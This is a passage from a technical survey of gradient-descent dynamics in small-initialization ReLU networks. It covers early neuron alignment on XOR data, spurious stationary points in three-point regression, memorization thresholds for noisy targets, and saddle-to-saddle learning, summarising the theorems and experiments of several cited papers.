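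The gap is narrower than it appears in the table. A step in the proof of the second row's result shows that each neuron of the small network stays within an angle of $\arcsin(\delta+\xi)$ of its axis throughout training, which is about 0.6° for $\delta+\xi=0.01$. It remains unproved that these angles vanish and that the four neurons become equally large.

There is a good reason to expect equal sizes. Suppose that the data are the four bare points and that each neuron sits exactly on its axis, so that it affects only its own point. Its squared norm $q$ then follows

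$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{q}{2(1+e^q)}.$$

Whatever its starting value, $q$ eventually grows like $\ln t$, as in the two-point example, so the ratio of any two squared norms tends to 1. If the data are clusters instead of single points, the neurons interfere slightly with one another, so this argument is no longer a proof.

In the simulations, Tsoy and Konstantinov started the four neurons with sizes between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-4}$, assigned in three different orders. In every run, the sizes eventually became almost identical and the weights approached the symmetric solution. Gradients shrink as the loss falls, so Tsoy and Konstantinov increased the learning rate exponentially late in training to reach this stage. The runs support the assumption for tight planar clusters, but wider clusters and higher dimensions would need separate tests. In their conference slides, they explicitly make the claim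 about the end of training conditional on the small network converging.

Tsoy and Konstantinov describe the final state as extreme simplicity bias because the network loses everything except the four directions. But this dataset contained nothing else useful to learn. Swapping the first two coordinates pairs every positive example with a negative one whose other coordinates are the same, so those other coordinates carry no information about the label. The result shows that random starting features become negligible, but not that the network would leave a second useful feature unused, as Morwani and colleagues' networks did.

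### An experiment with 4,096 neurons

Tsoy and Konstantinov tested the whole process on planar data, using a network with 4,096 ordinary ReLU neurons. The initialization scale was $\sigma=2^{-7}$, and gradient descent ran for 8,192 epochs, by which time training had essentially converged. In one of the two datasets, the lines through the two classes' clusters crossed at 90°, as in the theory, and in the other they crossed at 60°.

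At 90°, almost all the neurons ended up pointing at 0°, 90°, 180° or −90°, which are the extrema of $G$ and also the directions of the clusters. The result at 60° is more informative because the two sets of directions differ. With positive clusters at 0° and 180° and negative ones at 60° and 240°, a neuron at angle $\theta$ has

$$G=\frac{|\cos\theta|-|\cos(\theta-60^\circ)|}{8}.$$

The maxima are at −30° and 150°, perpendicular to the negative clusters, and the minima are at ±90°, perpendicular to the positive ones. Almost all the neurons ended up in these four directions, each 30° from the nearest cluster of its own class. This result rules out the simpler explanation that neurons turn toward cluster centres, and it extends the evidence to data without the symmetry the theorem requires.

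The initial weights did not have to be extremely small. The overall scale of the first layer grew only from 0.3 to 5.5 in the first case and to 5.9 in the second, a factor of less than 20. The quantity $m\sigma^2$, which must be small for the proof to hold, was 0.25.

The few neurons that did not align had smaller weights than the aligned ones. Some probably started near a direction that repelled them. For example, a positive neuron that starts close to $e_2$ turns away slowly at first and shrinks as it turns.

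The experiment supports the claim that the network uses few directions, but not that it uses few neurons. If all 4,096 neurons had the same norm, each would account for about 0.02% of the total squared norm. In the trained networks, no neuron's share was much above 0.1%, so hundreds of neurons must contribute to the output. XOR data also cannot test whether fast neurons outgrow slow ones, because all the extrema of $G$ in the plane have the same size, so nearly every neuron is prominent.

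### Stochastic gradient descent with many noisy coordinates

The four clusters so far have been tight. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied XOR with inputs that consist mostly of irrelevant coordinates. All $d$ coordinates are random signs, and the label is $-x_1x_2$. The first two coordinates form a vector of length $\sqrt2$, while the rest form one of length $\sqrt{d-2}$, or about 10 when $d=100$. Training uses stochastic gradient descent with a new batch at every step.

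The neurons must still turn toward four directions, here the four diagonals of the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Write an input as $z+q$, where $z$ contains the two relevant coordinates and $q$ the rest. The inputs $z+q$ and $-z+q$ have the same label. If the neuron's response to $q$ is larger than its response to $z$, it is active on both inputs or on neither, and their pulls along $z$ cancel. A net pull comes only from inputs where $z$ decides whether the neuron is active. For a neuron with input weights $v$, the probability of this is about

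$$\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{|v\cdot z|}{\|v\|}.$$

The pull on a neuron is therefore proportional to its current alignment with a useful direction. A random neuron's alignment is only about $1/\sqrt d$, but it grows exponentially, so it becomes large after a time proportional to $\log d$.

Glasgow proved that the neurons evolve almost independently during this phase. By its end, for each of the four directions, at least a tenth of the neurons have a large component along that direction. In the next phase, these neurons come to dominate the output. The group with the smallest output grows fastest, so the four groups even out. After training on about $d$ examples times a power of $\log d$, the network's average loss on new examples tends to zero as $d$ grows, while lazy networks need on the order of $d^2$ examples.

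Training both layers matters in the second phase. With fixed output weights, neurons grow linearly, and those outside the four groups might grow at a comparable speed and eventually contribute noticeably. When both layers train, a neuron's growth is proportional to its size, so the neurons that are already large stay larger than the rest. Glasgow presents the need to train both layers as a limit of the proof technique, not as proof that training one layer fails. Brutzkus and Globerson's networks succeeded with only one layer trained, but their data had no noisy coordinates.

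Glasgow's theorem needs no assumption about a four-neuron network, and its starting weights shrink only like a power of $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. But it covers only a particular distribution, with fresh examples at every step, and describes training only until the loss is small. Tsoy and Konstantinov's result applies to a fixed training set and describes the limit as training continues forever, but it depends on their convergence assumption.

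Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, extended Glasgow's analysis to Gaussian inputs, where many examples lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary. Individual neurons grow at different rates in this setting, so Braun and Imaizumi track the total size of the neurons in each of the four groups, and these totals stay nearly equal by symmetry. Their theorem bounds the average loss by a constant times $1/\sqrt{\log\log d}$. This factor tends to zero so slowly that it is still about 0.6 when $d$ is a million. More usefully, they also prove that once $d$ is large, the network correctly classifies points at any fixed distance from the boundary with high probability.

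The simulation used 400 neurons and 600-dimensional inputs. The neurons gradually aligned with the four directions, and the groups grew at similar rates. Other input distributions also worked if they were symmetric about those directions. When the inputs varied more along some axes than others, the network still learned the boundary, but the neurons moved in a less orderly way. Flipping 5% of the labels clearly reduced test performance, although it shifted the learned boundary only slightly.

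XOR has four clusters, which raises the question of whether more clusters mean more directions. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) gives one answer for a regression problem with several clusters, each with its own predictive direction. When training starts from small weights, every neuron specializes in a single cluster, and its weights end up in the plane spanned by that cluster's mean and predictive direction. Directions that mix clusters can be stationary points, but they are unstable, so neurons move away from them. In the two-class problem described earlier, by contrast, ReLU neurons tended to learn class averages rather than individual clusters.

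### When a simpler feature competes with XOR

Adding one coordinate can make XOR data linearly separable. Put the positive points at $(\pm1,0,h)$ and the negative ones at $(0,\pm1,-h)$, with $0<h<1$, so that the plane $x_3=0$ separates the classes with margin $h$. A positive neuron can settle in two kinds of direction. If it points at one positive point, it is inactive on the other three points and grows at a rate of $\sqrt{1+h^2}/8$. If it points along the third axis, it is active on both positive points and grows at a rate of $2h/8$. Negative neurons can settle in the same two kinds of direction relative to the negative points.

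The third axis gives faster growth only if $h>1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$. For smaller $h$, the four XOR-like directions are the prominent ones, even though a flat boundary would separate the data. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) reached the same qualitative conclusion by comparing the learning speeds of two simplified linear networks, one for each solution. When the linear margin is small enough, the network learns the XOR solution first and forms a nonlinear boundary. Ranking solutions' simplicity by growth rate can therefore differ from the usual ranking, in which a flat boundary is always simpler.

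LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a case where the linear feature dominates. They used Glasgow's setting but made a third coordinate agree with the label on all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. If one ignores the exceptions and rescales the XOR part to length one, their data correspond to $h\approx0.71$, which is above the threshold. The noisy coordinates also favor the shortcut, because the third coordinate pulls on a random neuron at full strength from the start, whereas the pull toward an XOR direction starts at about $1/\sqrt d$ of its eventual strength.

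They proved that when $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, the network relies on the shortcut even after seeing enough data to have learned XOR without it. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to zero where it disagrees. The shortcut also slows the learning of XOR, because the loss on most examples is already low and their gradients are therefore small. In a simulation with 10 neurons, 100 dimensions and $\lambda=0.1$, the shortcut component grew exponentially and then levelled off, while the XOR component stayed small.

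This case is closer than the symmetric clusters to the reliance on simple features that Shah and colleagues described, because the network does not use XOR even though XOR alone would classify every example correctly. The theorem does not establish whether the effect is permanent. For a constant $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR with a separate set of neurons, while the first set keeps the shortcut.

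## Regression data on which the first directions block a full fit

In regression, a network predicts numbers instead of classes, so we ask which function it fits rather than where it puts a decision boundary. On the classification data above, early alignment left neurons in every direction the boundary needed, two for a straight boundary and four for XOR. With numerical targets, a full fit can require directions that early alignment has already emptied of neurons. Boursier and Flammarion proved that this happens on a dataset of three points, however many neurons the network has.

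### Three points and one direction

Take three inputs on a line near −1, 0 and 1, with targets near 1, 0 and 1, and append a 1 to each input as before. With the rounded values, two neurons fit the data exactly, because

$$|x|=\phi(x)+\phi(-x)$$

equals 1, 0 and 1 at the three inputs. Both neurons have positive output weights, and their directions are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$.

Boursier and Flammarion use half the squared error as the loss, so $g_i=y_i-f(x_i)$. As in the five-point example, a positive neuron first turns toward the sum of $y_i\,(x_i,1)$ over the points that activate it. If all three points do, the sum is

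$$(-1,1)+(1,1)=(0,2),$$

and the neuron settles on the direction $(0,1)$, which gives a constant function.

A neuron that starts active on only one outer point first turns toward that point. If the outer inputs are at ±0.95, the vectors $(0.95,1)$ and $(-0.95,1)$ have a small positive inner product, so the neuron becomes active on the other outer point before it finishes turning. It then turns toward $(0,1)$ like the rest. If the outer inputs are exactly ±1, the inner product is zero, and these neurons would stall at 45° from $(0,1)$. From there they could later turn toward $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$ and complete the fit. The theorem therefore requires the outer inputs to lie strictly between −1 and 1, but the rounded values still give the right arithmetic for everything that follows.

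About a quarter of the positive neurons start inactive on all three points and never move. The rest align with $(0,1)$. Neurons with negative output weights shrink because no target is negative.

The aligned neurons act as one. If they are balanced and $q$ is the sum of their squared output weights, the network outputs the constant $q$, which follows

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=2q\left(\tfrac23-q\right).$$

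Starting from $q=10^{-6}$, the output takes about 10 units of time to reach 1/3 and another 3.4 to come within 1% of 2/3, and it levels off at 2/3. The constant 2/3 is the least-squares line for the three points. At that value the errors $y_i-f(x_i)$ are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, and the loss has fallen from 1/3 to 1/9.

### Why no later neuron repairs the fit

Once the output has reached 2/3, the remaining errors determine how small neurons grow. They take the place of the targets in the alignment function, which for a neuron with direction $(w,b)$ becomes

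$$H(w,b)=\frac13\left[\tfrac13\,\phi(b-w)-\tfrac23\,\phi(b)+\tfrac13\,\phi(b+w)\right]=\frac{\phi(|w|-|b|)}{9}.$$

A small balanced neuron now grows at rate $H$ if its output weight is positive and at rate $-H$ if its output weight is negative. Since $H$ is never negative, a neuron with a negative output weight cannot grow. Adding such a neuron in any direction either raises the loss or leaves it unchanged.

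Any ReLU neuron that is active at the middle point is also active on at least one outer point. A negative neuron that lowers the output at the middle point, where it is too high, therefore also lowers it at an outer point, where it is already too low. The harm there is at least as large as the gain in the middle.

$H$ is positive wherever $|w|>|b|$ and largest at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, the directions of the two-neuron fit, so positive neurons in this region could help reduce the training loss. But none are left there. The active positive neurons all point near $(0,1)$, where $H=0$, and the inactive ones have no gradient. The network has reached a spurious stationary point, a set of weights at which training stops although the training loss could be lower.

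### The theorem

Boursier and Flammarion's theorem covers a range of three-point datasets. The inputs and their appended coordinates can differ from the rounded values by up to 1/6, with the outer inputs strictly inside ±1. The outer targets can be from 1 to 7/6, and the middle target must be positive but below 1/6. These datasets fill a region of positive volume, so the failure does not depend on the data taking exact values.

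The starting weights are the same as in the alignment theorem, with scale $\lambda$. For every $\lambda$ below a threshold that depends only on the data, and for any number of neurons $m$, gradient flow converges to a network whose predictions on the three points lie on the least-squares line. The loss therefore converges to a positive value. As $\lambda\to0$, the trained network's function approaches the positive part of that line on all inputs, and a single ReLU neuron can compute this limit.

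The proof follows training through three phases:

1. The active positive neurons align with $\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$, the negative ones shrink, and the inactive ones stay where they are.
2. The aligned group grows until it nearly computes the least-squares line. At first it stays small and its members draw even closer together in direction. The final surge is too short for the negative neurons to become large or for the group to spread out.
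3. The network converges to the least-squares fit at an exponential rate. Near that fit, the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the loss still to be removed, so training cannot slow down early or wander off.

The second phase needs careful analysis because the group can change direction as it grows. In the rounded example, symmetry keeps the group's direction at $(0,1)$. In general, the early direction differs from the least-squares direction, and the proof must show that every neuron in the group stays active on all three points while turning from the first to the second.

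The same argument works for larger datasets that meet three conditions. First, all targets are positive and all pairs of inputs have positive inner products, which leaves a single direction for positive neurons. Second, the neuron in a one-neuron network stays active on every example throughout training. Third, no negative neuron can improve the least-squares fit. For three points, this third condition means that both outer points lie above the line.

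Whether the endpoint is a local minimum or a saddle depends on the starting weights. If $|u_j|>\|v_j\|$ for every neuron, balancedness keeps every output weight away from zero, and the endpoint is a local minimum. If the two are equal, some neurons can shrink to zero in the limit. The endpoint is then a saddle, because moving such a neuron slightly in a good direction with a positive output weight would lower the loss. Gradient flow does not make this move because the neuron's output weight stays negative as it shrinks to zero.

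### Why infinite width does not help

The result seems to contradict Chizat and Bach's 2018 proof that an infinitely wide two-layer network reaches the lowest possible loss when training converges. The argument depends on neurons of both output signs covering every direction throughout training. With that coverage, if the loss could still fall, some neuron would already point in a direction where it would grow.

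A differentiable activation preserves this coverage because the pull on a positive neuron fades to zero toward the edge of the region where the neuron is inactive on all the data. Neurons closer to that edge take longer to move away from it, so an infinitely wide network always contains some that have hardly moved.

With ReLU and finitely many examples, the pull on a neuron jumps at the point where the neuron becomes active on an example. In the three-point example, a balanced positive neuron that is only just active on the right-hand point immediately turns toward it at about 27° per unit of time. This opens a gap next to the inactive neurons, and the gap widens until the active positive neurons fill only a narrow cone around $(0,1)$. An infinite training set would also prevent the gap, because averaging over a continuous range of inputs smooths out the jumps.

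Leaky ReLU is an intermediate case. Its neurons are never completely inactive, so positive neurons that start near $(0,-1)$ also turn toward $(0,1)$, but they take arbitrarily long if they start close enough to $(0,-1)$. An infinitely wide network therefore keeps its coverage and fits the three points. If the width is fixed first and the weights are then made small enough, even the slowest neuron has time to align, and the network fails as it does with ReLU. Boursier and Flammarion expect infinitely wide leaky ReLU networks to fail too on more complicated data.

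The starting balance between the layers also affects the fit. If some neurons start with $\|v_j\|>|u_j|$ on the three-point data, sign changes in their output weights put positive neurons back into the missing directions, and the network reaches a perfect fit. Starting from unbalanced weights does not always lead to a perfect fit, since the 40-point run described earlier also started that way and its fit stayed incomplete.

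Extra neurons prevent some simpler failures. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives an example with one neuron and two training points, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that have positive targets and a negative inner product. If the neuron starts active only on $x_2$, gradient descent moves its weight vector $v$ along $x_2$, which pushes $v\cdot x_1$ further below zero. The neuron therefore never becomes active on $x_1$ and converges to a local minimum that is not global. A wide network would normally contain neurons that start active on $x_1$. In the three-point example, however, every positive neuron that starts in a useful direction leaves it before growing.

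Boursier and Flammarion believe such failures are common when there are more examples than input dimensions. They conjecture that for typical structured data the number of early directions does not grow with the number of examples, so with enough examples the network would have too few effective neurons to fit every point. Their proof covers only regression. They expect something similar in classification, where early alignment can also remove neurons from useful directions, but leave the question open.

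### A run with 200,000 neurons

To test the theorem, Boursier and Flammarion trained a network with 200,000 neurons on three points outside the range the theorem covers. They set $\lambda=10^{-3}$, started from balanced weights, and ran gradient descent for two million steps, by which time the weights had stopped changing. The network converged to the least-squares line.

| Input | Target | Least-squares prediction |
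|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 1.1 | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

For these points, the early direction is 21° from $(0,1)$ and the least-squares direction is about 5° from $(0,1)$, so the aligned neurons had to turn by roughly 16° as they grew. At the end, every neuron was active on all three points or on none. The negative neurons stayed too small to affect the fit.

The experiment shows that the theorem's bound of 1/6 is stricter than necessary. It also used finite steps, which might have let neurons jump across the boundaries between activation regions and escape, but they did not.

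### Noisy targets and the optimization threshold

In the three-point example, the network fails to learn part of the pattern. If the errors it leaves behind are random noise, the same failure can be useful. In their later paper, Boursier and Flammarion studied targets of the form

$$y_i=\beta^*\cdot x_i+\text{noise},$$

where $\beta^*$ is an unknown vector. The natural benchmark is ordinary least squares, the linear function with the smallest squared error on the training set. A wide ReLU network could do better on the training set by bending its function to pass through every noisy target.

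Early alignment has only two destinations here if the inputs $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely. Apart from the noise, the examples then come in mirror-image pairs, as in the linearly separable case, and a neuron is active on exactly one input of each pair. The expected sum that steers it is therefore half the total regardless of its direction:

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1_{v\cdot x>0}\;y\,x\big]=\tfrac12\,\Sigma\beta^*,\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^{\top}].$$

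Here $\mathbf 1_{v\cdot x>0}$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Positive neurons turn toward $\Sigma\beta^*$ and negative ones toward $-\Sigma\beta^*$.

A finite sample shifts these directions slightly. The theorem requires each positive neuron to be active on exactly the examples with $\beta^*\cdot x>0$, and each negative neuron on exactly the others. The assumptions leave a margin of order $1/\sqrt d$ for meeting this condition, while the sampling error is of order $d\sqrt{\log n/n}$. The error is smaller than the margin once $n$ exceeds a multiple of $d^3\log d$, which Boursier and Flammarion call the optimization threshold.

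Above this threshold, and for $\lambda$ below a multiple of $1/d$, they proved that a network of any width converges with high probability to

$$f(x)=\phi(\beta_+\cdot x)-\phi(-\beta_-\cdot x).$$

The vector $\beta_+$ is the least-squares solution on the examples with $\beta^*\cdot x\ge0$, and $\beta_-$ is the solution on the rest. Both estimate $\beta^*$, so the function is nearly linear. To fit a single noisy example, the network would need a neuron that is active on only some of the examples in one of these two sets, and no such neuron remains. The network therefore never memorizes the noise, however long it trains.

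The theorem makes some restrictive assumptions about the data. The inputs must be symmetric with a covariance close to the identity, and none may be nearly perpendicular to $\beta^*$. This last condition excludes Gaussian inputs because it leaves an empty gap around the hyperplane where the two groups of neurons switch on. The theorem also requires each output weight to start at least twice as large as the norm of the neuron's input weights, so that no neuron aligns too slowly.

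Above the threshold, the expected squared error on new data exceeds the unavoidable noise by an amount of order $d/n$, which vanishes as the training set grows. A network that fits every noisy target in a fixed dimension usually keeps some excess error however large the training set is, and in bad cases the excess grows. Early stopping can also prevent memorization, but here the network doesn't memorize the targets even when trained to convergence.

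### Testing the threshold

Boursier and Flammarion trained networks of 10,000 neurons from ordinary Gaussian starting weights on Gaussian inputs, which violate the gap condition. With five input dimensions and 500 examples, the network fitted the noisy targets and did much worse than least squares on new data. Only 31% of its neurons were within 26° of the least-squares direction or its opposite. With 5,000 examples, 91% were, and the test error was close to the noise level, even though the network still had far more weights (60,000) than examples.

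The change was gradual, and it depended on the target and the dimension:

| Target | Input dimensions | Examples at which full fitting stops | Examples needed to approach the noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | about 2,000 | about 3,000 |
| Linear | 10 | about 10,000 | about 80,000 |
| Average of five ReLU neurons | 5 | about 2,000 | about 17,000 |

When the dimension $d$ doubles, $d^3$ rises eightfold. In the experiments, the point where full fitting stopped rose about fivefold, and the number of examples needed to approach least squares rose about 27-fold. Two values of $d$ are too few to establish a power law, but the results suggest that the large sample requirement does not come only from a weakness in the proof. Boursier and Flammarion attribute the slower approach to least squares to a few neurons that have not aligned by the end of the early phase. These neurons later grow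 and fit individual examples, which lowers the training error slightly below that of least squares and raises the test error slightly above it.

Qiao and colleagues proposed a competing explanation for why such networks do not fit the noise. They argued, for inputs on a line, that gradient descent with large steps cannot settle at a perfect fit because the loss is too steep around it. To test this explanation, Boursier and Flammarion continued training a network that had been trained on 8,000 examples, reducing the step size from 0.01 to about $10^{-8}$. The training loss dropped only from about 0.082 to just above 0.0815. If large steps had been the only obstacle, the loss should have started to fall toward zero. Training from scratch with a step size ten times smaller also ended near the least-squares solution.

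The role of the activation is less clear. Chizat and Bach's theorem covers GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so an infinitely wide GELU network should fit the noise. A GELU network with 10,000 neurons did not, even with 500 examples, a number the ReLU network could fit. Switching the GELU network to the Adam optimizer changed little. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that GELU makes noise harder to fit because small weights keep its inputs near zero, where it is almost linear. The GELU result therefore shows that 10,000 neurons can be far from the infinite limit, but it is weak evidence for the ReLU mechanism.

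Diffusion models, which generate images, also go from memorizing their training data to generalizing as the dataset grows. So do transformers that learn regression tasks from examples in their input. Boursier and Flammarion cite both as motivation but say it is still unclear whether early alignment, unstable minima or something else causes this change.

### Linear targets without noise

Without noise, least squares fits a linear target exactly, so having only two directions blocks nothing. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, proved that gradient descent reaches this fit in the smallest possible network, which has one neuron with a positive output weight and one with a negative output weight. They trained both layers on the same $n$ Gaussian inputs throughout, with targets $a\cdot x$. If $n$ is at least a constant times $d$, and the starting weights are below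 a fixed fraction of $\sqrt{\|a\|}$, the network converges to

$$\phi(a\cdot x)-\phi(-a\cdot x)=a\cdot x$$

at an exponential rate, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in $d$.

The difficulty is that the loss has infinitely many bad stationary points. At some of them both neurons point along $a$, and the network computes

$$(c+1)\,\phi(a\cdot x)-c\,\phi(a\cdot x)=\phi(a\cdot x)$$

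for some $c>0$. The output is correct on half of all inputs and zero on the other half. Neither neuron is active on the half that the network gets wrong, so no gradient comes from there. The loss does not curve downward in any direction at these points, which rules out the usual arguments that gradient descent escapes saddles. Tinaz and colleagues therefore followed the weights from the start. From a small start, the two neurons turn in opposite directions before they grow, and this keeps them away from the bad points. In a run that started near $1.5a$ instead, training stalled at one of them.

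Tinaz and colleagues also had to control the drift in $u_j^2-\|v_j\|^2$ that finite steps cause, because it could add up over infinitely many steps. They bounded the drift in each step by a multiple of the squared distance to the exact fit. That distance shrinks exponentially late in training, so the total drift stays finite.

The theorem fixes the signs of the output weights in advance. With random signs, the two-neuron network got stuck in the runs where both signs were the same, which happens half the time. Two ReLU neurons with positive output weights can never produce a negative output, so they cannot represent a linear function. With ten neurons, the chance that all the signs agree is 0.2%.

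Compared with Boursier and Flammarion's theorem, this one allows Gaussian inputs and needs far fewer examples, but it covers only two neurons and targets without noise.

### Which neurons carry the solution

Extra neurons make the exact fit ambiguous. Let $\hat a=a/\|a\|$, and choose unit vectors $e$ and $e'$ on opposite sides of $\hat a$, each at an angle $\gamma$ from it. Four neurons can then compute

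$$p\big[\phi(e\cdot x)-\phi(-e\cdot x)+\phi(e'\cdot x)-\phi(-e'\cdot x)\big]=2p\cos\gamma\;(\hat a\cdot x).$$

With $p=\|a\|/(2\cos\gamma)$, this equals the target for any angle $\gamma$ below 90°, even though no neuron points along $\hat a$ or $-\hat a$ when $\gamma>0$. The error is zero on every input, so training from such a network would never change it. A perfect fit therefore does not require neurons to point along these two directions.

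In Tinaz and colleagues' four-neuron runs, the individual neurons did not align with the target, but the weighted sum of the positive neurons and that of the negative neurons each did. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* proves that every neuron aligns if the initial weights are small enough. The theorem holds for any width of at least two and for stochastic gradient descent on a fixed set of Gaussian inputs. The two findings probably differ because of the scale of the initial weights.

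Among all the networks that compute the target, the aligned ones, in which every active neuron points along $\hat a$ or $-\hat a$, also have the smallest sum of $|u_j|\,\|v_j\|$. At $\gamma=60°$, the sum for the four-neuron network above is twice as large. Training includes no penalty on large weights, so the tendency toward aligned networks comes entirely from the path that training takes.

A linear target gives every positive neuron the same destination and the same final growth rate, and likewise for the negative ones. Growth rates therefore cannot determine which neurons in a group become large. The starting weights do. As with the mirror-image classes, only the sum of $|u_j|$ and the useful component of $v_j$ grows. With $s_j$ again the sign of the output weight, the growing part of neuron $j$ starts at

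$$h_j=\tfrac12\big(|u_j|+s_j\,\hat a\cdot v_j\big),$$

and the neuron's eventual share of its group's output is close to $h_j^2$ divided by the sum of $h_i^2$ over the group.

Suppose three balanced positive neurons start with the same norm, one along $\hat a$, one at 60° to it and one at 90°. Their values of $h_j$ are in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2, so they end up contributing in the ratio 16 : 9 : 4. A neuron that starts 10% larger than another in the same direction contributes 21% more. These shares settle during alignment and then barely change.

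In the runs with 4, 16 and 64 neurons, the logarithms of the predicted and actual shares correlated at 0.948 or higher at each width, and the typical error in a share was below 10%. In the 1,000-neuron run, all neurons were first within 3° of their destinations after 3,540 steps, but the loss did not fall below $10^{-6}$ until step 6,440.

The theorem requires very small starting weights. To reach an error of order $\varepsilon$, the product $|u_j|\,\|v_j\|$ has to start at order $\varepsilon^4/\sqrt m$, and the step size has to shrink roughly like $\varepsilon^3$. No neuron may start more than 120° from its destination, though in high dimensions random neurons almost always satisfy this. The guarantee covers training only up to a finite time, when the fit is already good. It is an open question whether the same run would go on to converge.

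## Later neurons, deeper networks and attention

The three-point network stopped at the least-squares line because no small neuron remained in a direction that could reduce the error. If such neurons remain, they can grow later, and the loss falls in steps. It stays nearly flat while they grow, drops when one becomes large, and flattens again. During each plateau, the weights are near a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

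### One cycle of learning

Alternating Gradient Flows, the approximation that Kunin and colleagues use to predict which neuron becomes large first, also covers the rest of training in two-layer networks. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are near zero, and active ones. Let $r(x)=y(x)-f(x)$ be the error that the active neurons leave. The utility of a dormant neuron measures how well its output matches this error:

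$$U(u,v)=\frac1n\sum_i r(x_i)\,u\,\phi(v\cdot x_i).$$

At the start every neuron is dormant, so $r=y$, and a neuron that increases its utility turns toward an extremum of $G$. Later, the remaining errors take the place of the labels, as they did in the function $H$ on the three-point data. One cycle has three steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns to increase its utility and grows at a rate that depends on it. The dormant neurons barely affect the output, so $r$ stays nearly constant and they move independently.
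2. The first neuron to reach a norm of order one becomes active. The others keep the directions and norms they have reached.
3. The active neurons train together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new error, and the cycle starts again.

Because of the second step, a neuron that just missed becoming active begins the next cycle almost fully grown, whereas each new neuron in the growing procedure that Maennel and colleagues described in 2018 starts with no prior growth. An active neuron can also shrink toward zero during the third step and become dormant again. The process ends when no dormant neurons are left or when the network reaches a local minimum.

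Kunin and colleagues worked through the cycles for a network that learns modular addition, which is addition on a clock face with $p$ hours. The network receives two copies of a fixed template of $p$ numbers, one rotated by $a$ places and the other by $b$, and has to output the template rotated by $a+b$ places. Each neuron squares the weighted sum of its inputs.

Any template is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The dormant neurons turn toward pure waves at the template's strongest frequency. Kunin and colleagues assume that a group of these neurons becomes active at once, and prove that six or more can fit that frequency exactly. Fitting it leaves the utility of the other frequencies unchanged, so the network learns the frequencies in order of strength.

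In the paper's example, $p=20$ and the template contains three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The predicted loss on each plateau is the sum of the squared strengths still to be learned, divided by $p$. It starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. A network with 18 neurons learned the waves from strongest to weakest, and its neurons ended up in groups, with the neurons in each group sharing a frequency.

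The times of the drops are harder to predict. The formula for modular addition gives only a lower bound, because it assumes that neurons align instantly. For dormant neurons of a given size, halving a wave's strength makes the bound eight times longer. To predict the actual times, Kunin and colleagues ran their algorithm numerically from the same starting weights as the network. The plotted predictions nearly coincide with training, but the main text gives no error figures, so readers can only judge the match by eye.

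### Perpendicular inputs: a proved case

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof of learning in steps for ReLU networks. It assumes balanced initial weights, the square loss and orthonormal inputs. As $\sigma\to0$, gradient flow then converges to a process that jumps from one saddle to the next, with one new neuron at each jump. The wait before each jump grows like $\ln(1/\sigma)$, so the theorem uses that as its unit of time.

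As in early alignment on such data, a positive neuron can respond only to the positive examples that activate it at the start. While it is dormant, it points along the sum of $y_ix_i$ over those of its examples that the network has not yet fitted, and it grows at a rate of

$$\rho=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum y_i^2},$$

with the sum over the same examples. Once the neuron is large, it fits all these examples and stops changing.

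In a dataset of three examples with labels 3, 4 and 2, neuron A responds to the first two and neuron B to the last two. A grows at a rate of $5/3$ and becomes active after $3/5=0.60$ units of time. B grows at a rate of $\sqrt{20}/3\approx1.49$, so by then it has completed 89% of its growth on a logarithmic scale. A now fits the example labelled 4, which leaves B with only the example labelled 2 to fit. B turns toward that example and its rate drops to $2/3$, so the last 11% of its growth takes another 0.16 units.

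The loss falls from 4.83 to 0.67 at rescaled time 0.60 and to zero at 0.76. Starting from scratch, B would have taken 1.5 units of rescaled time to fit the last example. With $\sigma=10^{-6}$, one such unit equals 13.8 units of ordinary training time, so the drops would come at ordinary times of roughly 8.3 and 10.5.

Town and colleagues trained a network of six neurons on 64 perpendicular examples. The loss dropped at the times this kind of calculation had predicted from the data and the starting weights alone.

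To fit an example, the network needs a neuron that responds to it and has the right output sign. The chance that none of $m$ random neurons meets both conditions is $(3/4)^m$, the same as for each direction on XOR data. For 64 examples split evenly between positive and negative labels, 24 neurons fit all of them with a probability of at least 94%. The required width grows only like $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of examples.

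Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples whose labels share its sign, so roughly $\log n$ neurons fit nearly all the data. If the labels are bounded, the final sum of the squared weights is of order $\sqrt n$, within a constant factor of the smallest sum that can fit the data. The smallest sum requires one neuron that responds to every positive example and one that responds to every negative example. A random network contains both only if its width is exponential in $n$. On these data, a network that wide learns a simpler function, with two effective neurons.

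The result needs at least as many input dimensions as examples. Town and colleagues suggest next trying inputs that are nearly perpendicular, and clusters whose centres are perpendicular.

### Why a wide network acts like a narrow one

At each saddle in these examples, most of the network is unused. Zhang and colleagues explain why such saddles exist in many architectures. They consider any layer that sums the outputs of interchangeable units, which can be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads.

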